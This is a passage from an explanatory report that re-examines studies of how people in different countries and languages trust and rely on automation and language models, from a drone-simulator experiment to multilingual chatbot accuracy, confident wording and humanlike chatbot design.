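Before the training, the students answered nine questions about their general trust in automation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Americans averaged 3.69, the Taiwanese 3.48 and the Turks 3.26, and all three differences were statistically significant. This order fits the prediction that people in dignity cultures start out more trusting, but it fits Hofstede's scores for power distance and uncertainty avoidance equally well.

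However, the nine questions were about phones. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on the same data, gives them in all three languages. The English version asks about "a smart phone", and the Turkish version about "cep telefonu", which means a mobile phone of any kind. The questions form three groups of three, and the gaps between countries depend heavily on the group:

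| Questions | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone improves my performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| Phone gives good information | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| Phone helps under workload or risk | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

Without the three questions about information, Turkey would average 3.36 and Taiwan 3.32, so Turkey would no longer rank last. Chien and colleagues suggest that Turkish students gave low answers to those questions because people in honor cultures have little faith in institutions and rules. A simpler possibility is that some of the Turkish students had a more basic phone in mind.

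Chien also tested the questionnaire for measurement invariance. The nine general questions and the nine questions about a specific system both failed the strict test for equal slopes across the three countries, and one question in each set seemed to be the main cause. Both sets passed a more lenient test. Chien concluded that researchers can compare total scores between countries, but the tests compared slopes, not baselines, so the levels of trust in the three countries may not be comparable.

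After each session, the students rated how much they trusted the target finder. Those who used the better version trusted it more than those who used the worse one. Turkish students trusted both versions less than American students did, and trusted the better version less than Taiwanese students did. Chien and colleagues report no test of whether reliability raised trust by different amounts in the three countries, which would have tested responsiveness directly.

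Reliability and country can be compared by effect size, which is the share of the variation in trust, from 0 to 1, that goes with one factor after setting the other factors aside. Calculated from the published test statistics, the effect of reliability on trust in the target finder was about 0.03. The effect of country was about 0.05 in the slow session and 0.02 in the fast one. For stated trust, country mattered about as much as a 20-point difference in reliability, and neither explained much of the variation between individuals.

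### Agreement with the target finder

The students' behavior looks very different. Chien and colleagues measured how often students agreed with the red and yellow cues, which they call compliance. Reliability had a large effect on compliance (effect size 0.772), while the effect of country was close to zero (0.003) and not statistically significant.

Much of the reliability effect is mechanical, though, because the students could see the images for themselves. Suppose a student ignores the target finder and judges every image by eye, correctly 80% of the time. In the better version, 80% of the boxes contain a real target. The student agrees with 80% of those and mistakenly agrees with 20% of the false alarms, which makes 68% of all boxes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In the worse version, if red and yellow cues are equally common, only half the boxes contain a target, and agreement falls to 50%.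 That is a drop of 18 points, even though the student ignores the system in both versions. Chien and colleagues similarly note that students corrected more false alarms in the worse version partly because there were more to correct.

The result does show that the students did not accept every cue. If they had, they would have agreed equally often with both versions, and their accuracy would have fallen from 80% with the better version to 60% with the worse one. Students in all three countries made up for most of the target finder's extra errors, so accuracy fell only from 84% to 80% among Americans, from 81% to 79% among Taiwanese students, and from 78% to 75% among Turkish students.

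Groups that agree equally often can also differ in when they agree. Turkish students accepted fewer of the boxes that contained real targets than the other two groups, and they rejected fewer false alarms than the Americans. The effect of country on accepting real targets was small but statistically significant (0.046). With the better version, Turkish students would have scored slightly higher if they had accepted every cue.

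### Checking and overreliance

Checking is a clearer measure of caution than agreement, because students chose whether to spend the three seconds it took. The table shows how often they checked, overall and for the two cues that came with a box.

| | All cues, both versions | Yellow, better version | Yellow, worse version | Red, better version | Red, worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
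| Taiwan | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Turkey | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Country significantly affected how often students checked the cues, but reliability had no significant effect overall, the reverse of the result for agreement. Turkish students checked less often than American and Taiwanese students, who did not differ significantly from each other. Students in all three countries checked red cues most often, although red cues were never less reliable than yellow ones. Chien and colleagues suggest that a prominent box prompted people to look for a false alarm.

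All three groups responded sensibly to the yellow cue's errors, shifting their checks towards it when it became less reliable, though overall rates of checking don't show this. American students checked yellow cues 14 percentage points less often than red ones with the better version, but only 2 points less often with the worse version, a shift of 12 points towards yellow. The shift was 9 points in Taiwan and 10 in Turkey. These are simple differences between averages, without a significance test, but they suggest that the groups differed more in how much they checked than in how they directed their checks when reliability changed.

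The Turkish results also show that people who report less trust in a system do not necessarily check it more. Turkish students reported the least trust and checked the least, although Chien and colleagues note that an earlier study had treated not checking as a sign of trust. Chien and colleagues think the Turkish students may have relied more on their own abilities than on the target finder's warnings. Someone who expects little from a system may see little point in spending three seconds to check whether it is right. In the dissertation, Chien instead suggests that checking the target finder led students to trust it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because students chose how often to check.

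A pattern across three national averages also doesn't show that distrustful individuals check less. Chien compared individual students' trust with how often they followed the target finder's suggestions. The correlation was 0.18 in the United States and 0.19 in Taiwan, so trust accounted for less than 4% of the variation in following in each country. In Turkey, the correlation was 0.06 and not statistically significant.

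Turkish students were also the most likely to follow the target finder when it was wrong. Chien and colleagues looked at the first decision after each student's first experience of a failure:

| Decision after the first failure | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the target finder | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Overreliance (followed it when it was wrong) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
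| Underreliance (rejected it when it was right) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The Turkish students, who said they trusted the system least, checked least and overrelied most. They followed the target finder about as often as the other groups did, but more often when it was wrong. People who check less have less information for telling good advice from bad, so they will accept more bad advice and may also reject more good advice. The difference in underreliance was significant over whole sessions, but not for this one decision.

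The difference in overreliance was also smaller over a longer period. Over whole sessions, the rates were 0.12 in the United States, 0.14 in Taiwan and 0.16 in Turkey. When Chien counted all decisions after a failure, the rate was 0.20 for both Turkish and American students and 0.16 for Taiwanese students. The large gap immediately after the first failure may partly reflect how quickly each group learned an unfamiliar task.

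### The cultural predictions

Chien and colleagues describe the differences between the three groups as consistent with ten hypotheses. Some of these are not about differences between cultures, such as the expectation that unreliable automation lowers trust everywhere. The specifically cultural predictions did less well:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| People in dignity cultures start with the most trust | American students gave the highest ratings, to phones |
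| People in honor and face cultures monitor more than those in dignity cultures | Turkish students checked least, and Taiwanese students did not check significantly more than Americans |
| People in honor cultures are slow to rely on a system again after it fails | Turkish students followed the next cue about as often as the others |
| People in face cultures keep following after a failure | Taiwanese students followed most often, but the differences between countries were not significant |
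| People in face cultures respond most to a system's purpose | Not supported |

The failed prediction about monitoring is the most informative because it shows how much room a prediction about several countries can leave for interpretation. Wariness of betrayal was expected to make people in honor cultures monitor a machine closely. The opposite happened in Turkey, and the 2018 article says this disconfirms the hypothesis. Chien's dissertation calls the same result a partial confirmation because Taiwanese students monitored the machine more than Turkish students did.

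Some of the hypotheses reported as confirmed are also doubtful. Chien, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Influence of Cultural Factors in Dynamic Trust in Automation*, took lower Turkish ratings as confirmation that operators from honor cultures are the slowest to repair trust after a failure. But a low rating at the end of a session is not evidence of slow recovery, and the decisions after the first failure showed no such delay. Another hypothesis was that Americans and Turks would be more self-confident than Taiwanese students and so would use the system differently. The 2018 article counts it as confirmed because Americans and Taiwanese used the target finder better than Turks did, although the hypothesis had grouped Americans with Turks.

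The students' own values did not match the national scores behind the predictions either. Chien gave them a questionnaire that measures Hofstede's dimensions in individuals. Turkish students scored lowest on power distance, although Turkey has the highest score of the three countries in Hofstede's data. American students scored highest on uncertainty avoidance, although the national scores predicted they would score lowest. Chien attributes the mismatch to differences in age, education and gender between these students and Hofstede's IBM employees. Because the Turkish students reported so little deference to authority, deference in Turkish society cannot easily explain their behavior.

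Within countries, students' cultural values correlated only weakly, if at all, with their general trust. Uncertainty avoidance and individualism each had a correlation of just over 0.2 with general trust in the United States, and none of the three cultural dimensions correlated significantly with it in Taiwan or Turkey. Across the whole sample, agreeableness, a personality trait, had a correlation of 0.22 with trust, slightly above the 0.18 for individualism, the highest for any cultural dimension.

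### Showing students why a drone should change course

Cultural theory predicted the results better on the students' other task, steering the drones. *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of automated help with steering. The first highlighted possible collisions on the map and left the student to choose a new route. The second worked out a new route and asked for permission to use it, without showing the reason. The third highlighted the possible collisions and also asked for permission to use a new route. A control group had no help with steering. The collision detector was right 90% of the time, and the new routes always avoided the collision.

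The researchers expected people in face cultures to accept recommendations that they did not understand, because the recommendations came from an authority. They expected the others to be more reluctant. Chien's dissertation gives the average number of automated route points that students accepted:

| | Reason hidden | Reason shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Taiwan | 11.3 | 14.7 |
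| Turkey | 4.3 | 13.0 |

When the reason was hidden, Taiwanese students accepted significantly more than the other two groups, as predicted. This is the experiment's best evidence that culture affects reliance. But showing the reason, a small change to the display, reduced the gap between Taiwan and Turkey from 6.9 to 1.7, and the remaining differences between countries were not significant. Highlighting may have worked partly by drawing attention to conflicts that students would otherwise have missed.

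Chien and colleagues explain this with the example of a thermostat. Someone who can see the room temperature and the setting can predict when the heating will come on, so they do not need to trust the device. If the thermostat shows neither, using it requires a belief about what it will do. Consistent with this, students who trusted the system more also accepted more routes when the reason was hidden, with a correlation of 0.30. When the reason was visible, the correlation was 0.09 and not significant.

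When the reason was hidden, the link between trust and acceptance was strongest in Turkey, at 0.44. Turkish students' answers about trust therefore had some meaning, even though they did not predict how the same students used the target finder. When the reason was shown, Turkish students still reported less trust than the others but accepted nearly as many routes. A clearer display can evidently make people's use of a system more similar across countries without doing the same for the trust they report.

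The three groups did not differ significantly in trust when the system only highlighted conflicts. Turkish students trusted this version more than the one that also proposed a route, while Americans and Taiwanese showed no clear difference in trust between the two. The Turkish students' low trust may therefore have been more about giving up control than about automation in general.

### Skill, sampling and the number of observations

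The students in each country came from one university, so any difference between the student bodies looks like a difference between nations. In the 2020 article, Chien, Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may have differed in computer skills, experience with automation and field of study. They describe the Americans as information science students and the others as business students. In their 2017 public data archive, *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, which has the same title as the dissertation, they instead name a computer science department in Taiwan and a psychology department in Turkey. Two thirds of the American and Taiwanese students were women, compared with 79% of the Turkish students.

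The control group provides some evidence that skill mattered. Its members steered without automated help, so trust in a steering aid could not affect their results. Turkish students in this group still let their drones come dangerously close to each other about a third more than the others did, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students from all three countries performed about equally well when they had both highlighting and proposed routes. If Turkish students found the steering harder, they would have had less time to check images, which could explain both their low rate of checking and their errors with the target finder. In that case, practice would reduce the difference regardless of culture.

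The published statistics also probably overstate how certain the results are. The 360 students completed 720 sessions, and the design had 48 combinations of country, reliability, steering aid and drone speed. Most of the tests of behavior use 672 error degrees of freedom (a measure of the independent information available), which is 720 minus 48. This suggests that the analysis treated each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. For comparisons between countries, the figure should be 336, because it depends on the number of students rather than the number of sessions.

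How much this matters depends on how similar a student's two sessions were. In the worst case, where they were identical, the test statistics for country and reliability would be half as large as published. The differences between countries in checking and in overreliance after the first failure would remain significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. The reported finding that reliability affected checking differently in different countries would no longer be significant, with its p-value rising from 0.03 to about 0.18. The effect of reliability on trust would remain clearly significant.

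The students were also beginners who spent 20 minutes using a simulator and risked nothing by being wrong. Professional drone operators have more practice and more to lose, and might check differently.

The data archive includes the simulator, the questionnaire in three languages and the survey answers, so other researchers can repeat the experiment or test whether the trust questions have equal baselines. Some later work has focused on measuring trust within one language. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) tested a questionnaire on 300 people, who rated robot vacuum cleaners and other systems after watching videos about two minutes long. Such a scale may suit Chinese speakers better than a translated one, but it cannot show whether they trust or check machines differently from people elsewhere. Researchers would need to study that at several universities or workplaces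 in each country, using a system whose reliability changes while the same people use it.

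## Bilingual speakers relying on a language model in two languages

In the drone experiment, students in all three countries used target finders with the same error rates, but the language models behind chatbots make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and more mistakes about some countries. If reliance followed reliability, people would rely less on a model in the languages where it makes more mistakes. Researchers can study this with bilingual people, who can use the same model in both of their languages.

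### Accuracy by language and country

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI models in one study correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Another evaluation, in 83 languages, found that models performed substantially worse in those that use non-Latin scripts or have few digital resources.

The figures of 79% and 12% match the averages that Myung, Lee and colleagues reported in *BLEnD* (2024). They asked 16 models the same 500 everyday questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, about each of 16 countries and regions. An answer counted as correct if anyone in a group of local people, usually five, had also given it. The models averaged 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran and 21% for Northern Nigeria.

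The US questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the 67-point gap reflects both a weaker command of Amharic and less knowledge of Ethiopia. Knowledge of the country matters even when the language is the same. GPT-4, the best of the models, scored 32 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea, even though both sets of questions were in Korean.

For *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues added more places and tested newer models. The table gives the percentage of short answers that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got right when the questions about a place were in a local language and when they were in English:

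| Place and local language | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Singapore, Malay | 76.6% | 85.2% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

A Moroccan who switches to English gets better answers about Morocco, but they are still about half as accurate as answers about Singapore. The top-ranked team used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and gave it passages about each region, but this did not close the gap. Its system scored 32% in Moroccan Arabic, and its average over all the places was the same as GPT-4.1's.

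These scores understate accuracy, probably by more in some languages than in others, because the grading program looked for words that local people had used. When one team had people grade its Persian answers instead, the score rose by 18 points. With multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 reached 85% on Morocco. The scores could also overstate accuracy, because the original questions have been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on them. Some teams had perfect scores on China. The table uses only places that Ousidhoum and colleagues added later.

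Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate command of a language from knowledge of a culture. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Only some of the questions required local knowledge. On the rest, every model they compared did better in English. The average handicap in the other languages was 0.79 on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the odds of a correct answer by more than half. With that handicap, a model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 64% chance in another language. The chance would be about 73% in French and 54% in Telugu or Nepali.

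On questions about local culture, the handicap shrank or reversed, falling from 1.22 to 0.27 in Telugu and Nepali. This suggests that models can recall some knowledge of a culture more easily in that culture's own language, although a weak command of the language often hides the advantage. Translation may explain part of the effect, because a question about a local custom can lose its meaning in English, but native speakers had removed the badly translated questions. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest handicaps and answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language.

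Developers often report accuracy in other languages as a percentage of the English score. For five older Claude models, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives 94–97% in Japanese, 78–91% in Swahili and 53–80% in Yoruba. Even a figure of 95% can mean considerably more errors. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.0% in English and 77.1% in Japanese. The Japanese score is 95% of the English one, but the error rate is about a fifth higher, at 22.9% compared with 19.0%.

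A country's trust in AI does not seem to follow how well models perform in its languages. Models do poorly in Hausa and Yoruba, two of the main languages of Nigeria, where trust is high, and fairly well in Japanese, although trust in Japan is low.

### Confident wording in five languages

Most users can see how confidently a model words an answer but never see its error rate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how often wrong answers are worded confidently and how people react to confident wording. The study tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

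Models rarely express confidence unless a user asks for it, so the researchers prompted them to. In each language, ten people wrote five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. The researchers used the ten most common in a prompt with ten worked examples, half of them certain ("I'm sure it's A") and half uncertain ("It might be B"). Each model then answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in the same style, three times, with different examples each time. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects.

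Three speakers of each language then rated, from 1 to 7, how certain GPT-4o's expressions sounded. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak ("I think it could be"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("It is most likely"), and 6 or 7 as strong ("It is definitely"), and the majority decided the category. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, and lowest in Mandarin. For the Llama models, the researchers trained classifiers to imitate the human raters.

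The wording varied across languages in ways linguists had already found among human speakers. Strong expressions made up 42% of GPT-4o's total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

Confident answers were wrong more often outside English. When GPT-4o expressed strong confidence, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. It was still slightly more accurate when it sounded sure. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever wording they used, so readers could not have judged their accuracy from their tone.

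Newer models also seem to vary by language. Claude is most cautious in English and most candid about its own limitations in Dutch, according to *One Model, Many Personalities*, product manager hilaryan's account of research that Anthropic published in July 2026. Anthropic's researchers suspect that uneven training data is the cause.

### The same person in two languages

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced hardly any weak expressions in it. All participants described themselves as advanced or better in both languages.

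Participants saw 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, in random order within each language. Half the participants began with English. The questions were hard geography trivia, such as the capital of Malawi, so that few people would know the answer. Each question appeared above the beginning of an AI response, for example "It is most likely", with the answer left out. Participants chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later. In each language, five of the responses used strong expressions, 15 used moderate ones, five used weak ones, and five were plain, such as "The answer is".

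Comparing the same person's reliance in two languages rules out many of the explanations that make comparisons between countries hard to interpret. Suppose an American relies on 60% of a model's confident answers in English, and a Japanese person relies on 80% in Japanese. The difference could come from language, personality, nationality, schooling or experience with chatbots. If one person relies on 60% in English and 80% in Japanese, nothing that stays the same about that person can explain the difference. A strong tendency to trust, for example, would raise both figures.

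Culture can still affect the results when the same person is tested in both languages. Reading Japanese may evoke habits that a person learned among Japanese speakers, which would fit Smith and colleagues' view that situations bring out different cultural logics in the same people. A person may also be more fluent in one language than the other, and advanced bilinguals may not react like people who speak only one language.

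### Calculating overreliance risk

Rathi and colleagues combined the two parts of the study in one measure:

Overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

This is the probability that a confident answer is wrong and that the person who receives it relies on it. Multiplying the two shares assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a correct one. That holds in this experiment, where participants never saw the answers, but in ordinary use people would notice some mistakes.

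The table gives the figures for GPT-4o. The last three rows divide each language's figure by the English one.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Reliance, relative to English | 1 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
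| Errors, relative to English | 1 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Risk, relative to English | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.57 |

The risk in Japanese was 1.57 times the risk in English, and more of the gap came from the model than from its users. Users relied more on confident wording in Japanese, which raised the risk by a factor of 1.19. More of the model's confident answers were also wrong in Japanese, which raised it by a factor of 1.32. The change in users' behavior alone would have raised the risk from 7.47% in English to 8.89%, and the change in the model's errors alone would have raised it to 9.85%.

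People relied on confident wording less in French and German than in English, but the risk was still higher in those two languages because GPT-4o more often worded wrong answers confidently.

The risk depended more on the model than on the language. With the smaller Llama model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The formula uses the same reliance figures for every model, so the differences between models come entirely from their errors.

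A high risk does not always mean that people rely too much. If looking something up always gives the correct answer, relying on a confident English answer makes sense as long as a mistake would be less than about nine times as bad as having to look it up (1 ÷ 0.1126). For Japanese, the limit is about seven times. People should therefore have been slightly more careful in Japanese, but they were less careful. In French and German, participants relied less where errors were more common, as they should. They could not have learned this from the experiment, because nobody told them which answers were right. They were responding to the wording and to whatever they already believed about AI.

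### Why more hedging in Japanese did not protect readers

Participants relied more on every kind of expression in Japanese than in English, including the weak ones, so GPT-4o's frequent expressions of doubt in Japanese did not necessarily make Japanese readers safer. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" and "maybe" by default. Readers can learn little about how sure a speaker is from a phrase that accompanies most statements, so they have reason to discount it.

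If readers rely more on a model's answers in one language, that can cancel the benefit of more frequent hedging in that language, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers in English, 50 sound confident and 50 are hedged. If readers follow 66% of the confident answers and 30% of the hedged ones, they follow 48 wrong answers in all. In Japanese, 30 sound confident and 70 are hedged. Readers would follow 41 if they reacted as they do in English, but if they follow 79% of the confident answers and 50% of the hedged ones, they follow 59.

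The published risk figures do not capture this effect, because the formula covers only confident answers and does not account for how common they are. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's expressions were strong, so about 3.1% of all answers were confident, wrong and likely to be followed (0.42 × 7.47%). If strong expressions made up less than about 27% of the Japanese total, such answers would be rarer in Japanese than in English. The argument that hedging fails to protect Japanese readers therefore depends on how they react to hedged answers, not on the ratio of 1.57.

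The grading of the expressions could also explain part of the result. Rathi and colleagues chose raters whose judgments agreed with their own on a trial set. This made the grades more comparable across languages, but it may have imposed a single idea of what counts as weak. The most common weak expression in Japanese was "da to omou", roughly "I think". If ordinary Japanese readers hear it as moderately confident, relying on it is less of a mistake than its grade implies. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, applied to phrases instead of survey questions. The grading cannot explain why people also relied more on strong expressions in Japanese.

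Asking models to hedge may still help, because people relied on plain answers even more than on strong expressions of confidence, and models give plain answers unless a user asks for something else. But the hedge has to be worded so that readers of that language take it as a warning.

### How far the split between people and system can be trusted

The English reliance figure of 66.34% averages all three bilingual groups, so comparing it with the figure for another language partly loses the advantage of testing the same people twice. For example, reliance on strong expressions appears 12 points lower in French than in English, yet Rathi and colleagues report that the French speakers reacted to them in roughly the same way in both languages. The French speakers were probably more cautious than the other bilingual speakers.

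The Japanese speakers may likewise have been less cautious in English than the average. Suppose the French speakers relied on the model equally in both languages and the German speakers relied on it ten percentage points more in English than in German. For the three groups to average 66.34%, the Japanese speakers must then have relied on about 73% of confident answers in English. The factor that people contribute to the increase in risk would fall from 1.19 to 1.09.

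The model's factor is also uncertain. When told to express confidence, GPT-4o did so in 77% of its Japanese attempts but only 29% of its English ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. If it failed to express confidence more often on hard questions, the remaining answers would make it look more accurate in English than it is. Across all the questions, GPT-4o's error rate was only 1.20 times as high in Japanese as in English, compared with 1.32 times for confident answers. With 1.20 as the model's factor, the model and its users would contribute about equally to the published gap.

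The researchers also measured the two factors on different questions. They used academic multiple-choice questions for errors and geography trivia for reliance, so nobody knows how often the model would have been wrong on the trivia. Participants also lost nothing by relying on a wrong answer.

The samples were small. If each of the 45 Japanese speakers saw all five strong expressions, the 78.91% comes from 225 decisions. Chance could move that figure by about five percentage points either way if the decisions were independent, and by more than that here because one person's decisions tend to be alike. With only five strong expressions in each language, a single odd phrase could also shift the average noticeably.

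The three models date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have a smaller disadvantage outside English. But the five languages have plenty of text online. In languages with less, such as Amharic or Yoruba, a larger share of confident answers is probably wrong, and no comparable experiment has measured how readers of those languages react to a model's wording.

### How a poor experience in one language affects another

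A person who uses a model in two languages may not judge its performance in each language separately. A bilingual journalist who finds that a writing assistant handles Spanish idioms badly could stop using it for English articles too, even though its English is better. Economists would call this a violation of choice independence, the principle that experience with one option should not affect the choice between unrelated options.

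Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap!* with 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs. Each wrote two advertisements for the charity WWF, one in English and one in Spanish, with bonuses for the most persuasive. Half began in English and half in Spanish. Participants could ask a writing assistant based on the smaller Llama 3.1 model to draft text. On standard tests, this model followed instructions and handled persuasive text better in English than in Spanish.

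Writers who began in English asked for 28 drafts of English text. Those who had already used the assistant in Spanish asked for ten, 64% fewer (p = 0.04), and their final English advertisements resembled the assistant's text less. The effect of beginning in English was less clear. Those writers asked for more Spanish drafts than writers who began in Spanish, but their Spanish advertisements were no closer to the assistant's text.

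However, each comparison is between different people. The group that began in English asked for more drafts in both languages than the group that began in Spanish. Spillover from the first language could explain this pattern, but so could a few enthusiastic users who happened to be in the English-first group. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found similar spillover, including one in which an AI system's errors on one prediction task made people less willing to use it for another.

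Even if the effect is real, it may be rational. The same model writes in both languages, so bad Spanish is some evidence about the quality of its English, especially for people who do not know how much accuracy varies between languages. Using the assistant less also did no measurable harm here. When 720 people in the United States read one of the texts and then divided £1.50 between themselves and WWF, the order of the languages made no difference to how much they gave.

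If a model's poor performance in one language lowers people's trust in AI overall, trust should be lower where models work badly in the local language, even among people who also use English. In several of the countries surveyed, trust was higher instead. This may be because many people avoid using models in the local language from the start.

### Which languages people choose for AI

Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied the languages people chose in 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot. The conversations came from 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English. In Asia and Africa, it was larger.

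People generally used the languages in which models worked better. Daepp and Slaughter compared the use of each language with the average score of 15 models on a harder version of MMLU. Languages that scored below about 65, even Arabic, were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above 65, use generally rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 for African languages, which were almost absent from the conversations.

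This is some of the better evidence that reliance follows reliability, because it concerns what people did with a real product. But languages with high scores also tend to have more text online and richer speakers, and in many African countries students learn in English. Early users may also have been unusually likely to know English. Daepp and Slaughter describe the link but do not claim that poor performance caused people to avoid a language.

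The preference for English helps to explain why trust can be high in countries where models handle the local languages badly. The task matters too. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of countries, and was more common in poorer countries, while leisure use was more common in richer ones. When people in Nigeria and Finland say how much they trust AI, they may therefore be thinking of different tasks as well as different languages.

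Models have improved in many languages since 2024, and Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating each improvement as a natural experiment. If people began to use Yoruba more with a model after it got better at Yoruba, but did not use it more in languages where it had not improved, reliability would be a much more convincing explanation than culture or income.

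## A chatbot made more humanlike for users in several countries

If trust follows reliability, people should not trust a chatbot more because it has a name, uses emojis or asks friendly questions, since none of these makes its answers more accurate. Many researchers fear that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a machine, leads people to trust a system beyond its abilities or to depend on it emotionally. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested part of this concern with 3,500 people, who all talked to GPT-4o in a national language of their country.

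### How humanlike the chatbot seemed in ten countries

The researchers began with 1,100 people, 200 in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries, between August and October 2024. Participants chatted with the chatbot for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as cooking, then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

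Schimmelpfennig and colleagues noticed these two groups only after seeing the scores, and grouping countries that way tends to exaggerate a gap. But the division exactly matches the one in the global surveys, with six emerging economies in one group and four advanced economies in the other. The researchers looked at culture instead of income and found that ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation (0.52) was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). A theory that classes Japan and South Korea as face cultures would not have predicted that they would resemble Germany and the United States.

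Experience with AI does not seem to explain the gap, since heavy users gave about the same ratings as light users. The model's weaker performance in some languages cannot explain all of it either, because Nigerians and Americans both chatted in English, yet their countries ended up in different groups.

The ratings may be weaker evidence of people's beliefs than they appear. Although 75% of participants rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). These percentages are rough, because an AI model sorted the answers and the human coders who checked a sample often disagreed with each other. But many people evidently call a chatbot conscious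 when a questionnaire raises the idea and do not think of it otherwise.

### Four versions of one model

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They changed GPT-4o's instructions to make it more or less humanlike in two ways.

One was its design, which was either humanlike or machine-like. The humanlike chatbot had a human emoji as its picture and a local equivalent of the name Alex. It wrote informally, with emojis, and varied the length of its messages and the speed of its replies. The machine-like chatbot had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, consistent style.

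The other was its sociability. A sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one kept to facts and the task. The two designs and two levels of sociability made four versions, and each participant talked to one. All participants knew they were talking to an AI system.

Compared with the plainest version, the humanlike design alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, sociability alone by 0.18, and both together by 0.39, the sum of the separate effects. This combined increase was little more than half the 0.69-point gap between the two groups of countries in the earlier experiment.

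The changes had no significant effect on how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of whether appearance affects trust when perceived competence stays the same.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say in their introduction that the changes increased anthropomorphism in all the countries they tested, but their analysis of each country finds a significant effect on the humanlike rating in only three of the six. If the true effect were 0.39 points everywhere, a sample of 100 people per version would detect it about 63% of the time, so on average nearly four of the six countries would show a significant result, and three would not be unusual. The data are therefore consistent with an effect of the same size in every country, but they do not establish that there was an effect in every country.

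### The trust game

The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and had them play a trust game, which economists use to measure trust through decisions about money. Each participant had 100 points, worth $2.50, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent. The AI then decided how much of the tripled amount to return, and the game ended.

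Suppose a participant sends 60 points and keeps 40. The AI receives 180. If it returns half, the participant ends up with 130 points, 30 more than at the start. If it returns nothing, the participant has only 40. In general, someone who sends *x* points to an AI that returns a fraction *r* of what it receives ends up with

100 − *x* + 3*rx* = 100 + *x*(3*r* − 1)

Sending points therefore increases a person's winnings if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives. Someone who cares only about their average winnings should send everything if they expect more than a third back, and nothing if they expect less. Most people who send only some of their points are probably limiting their risk.

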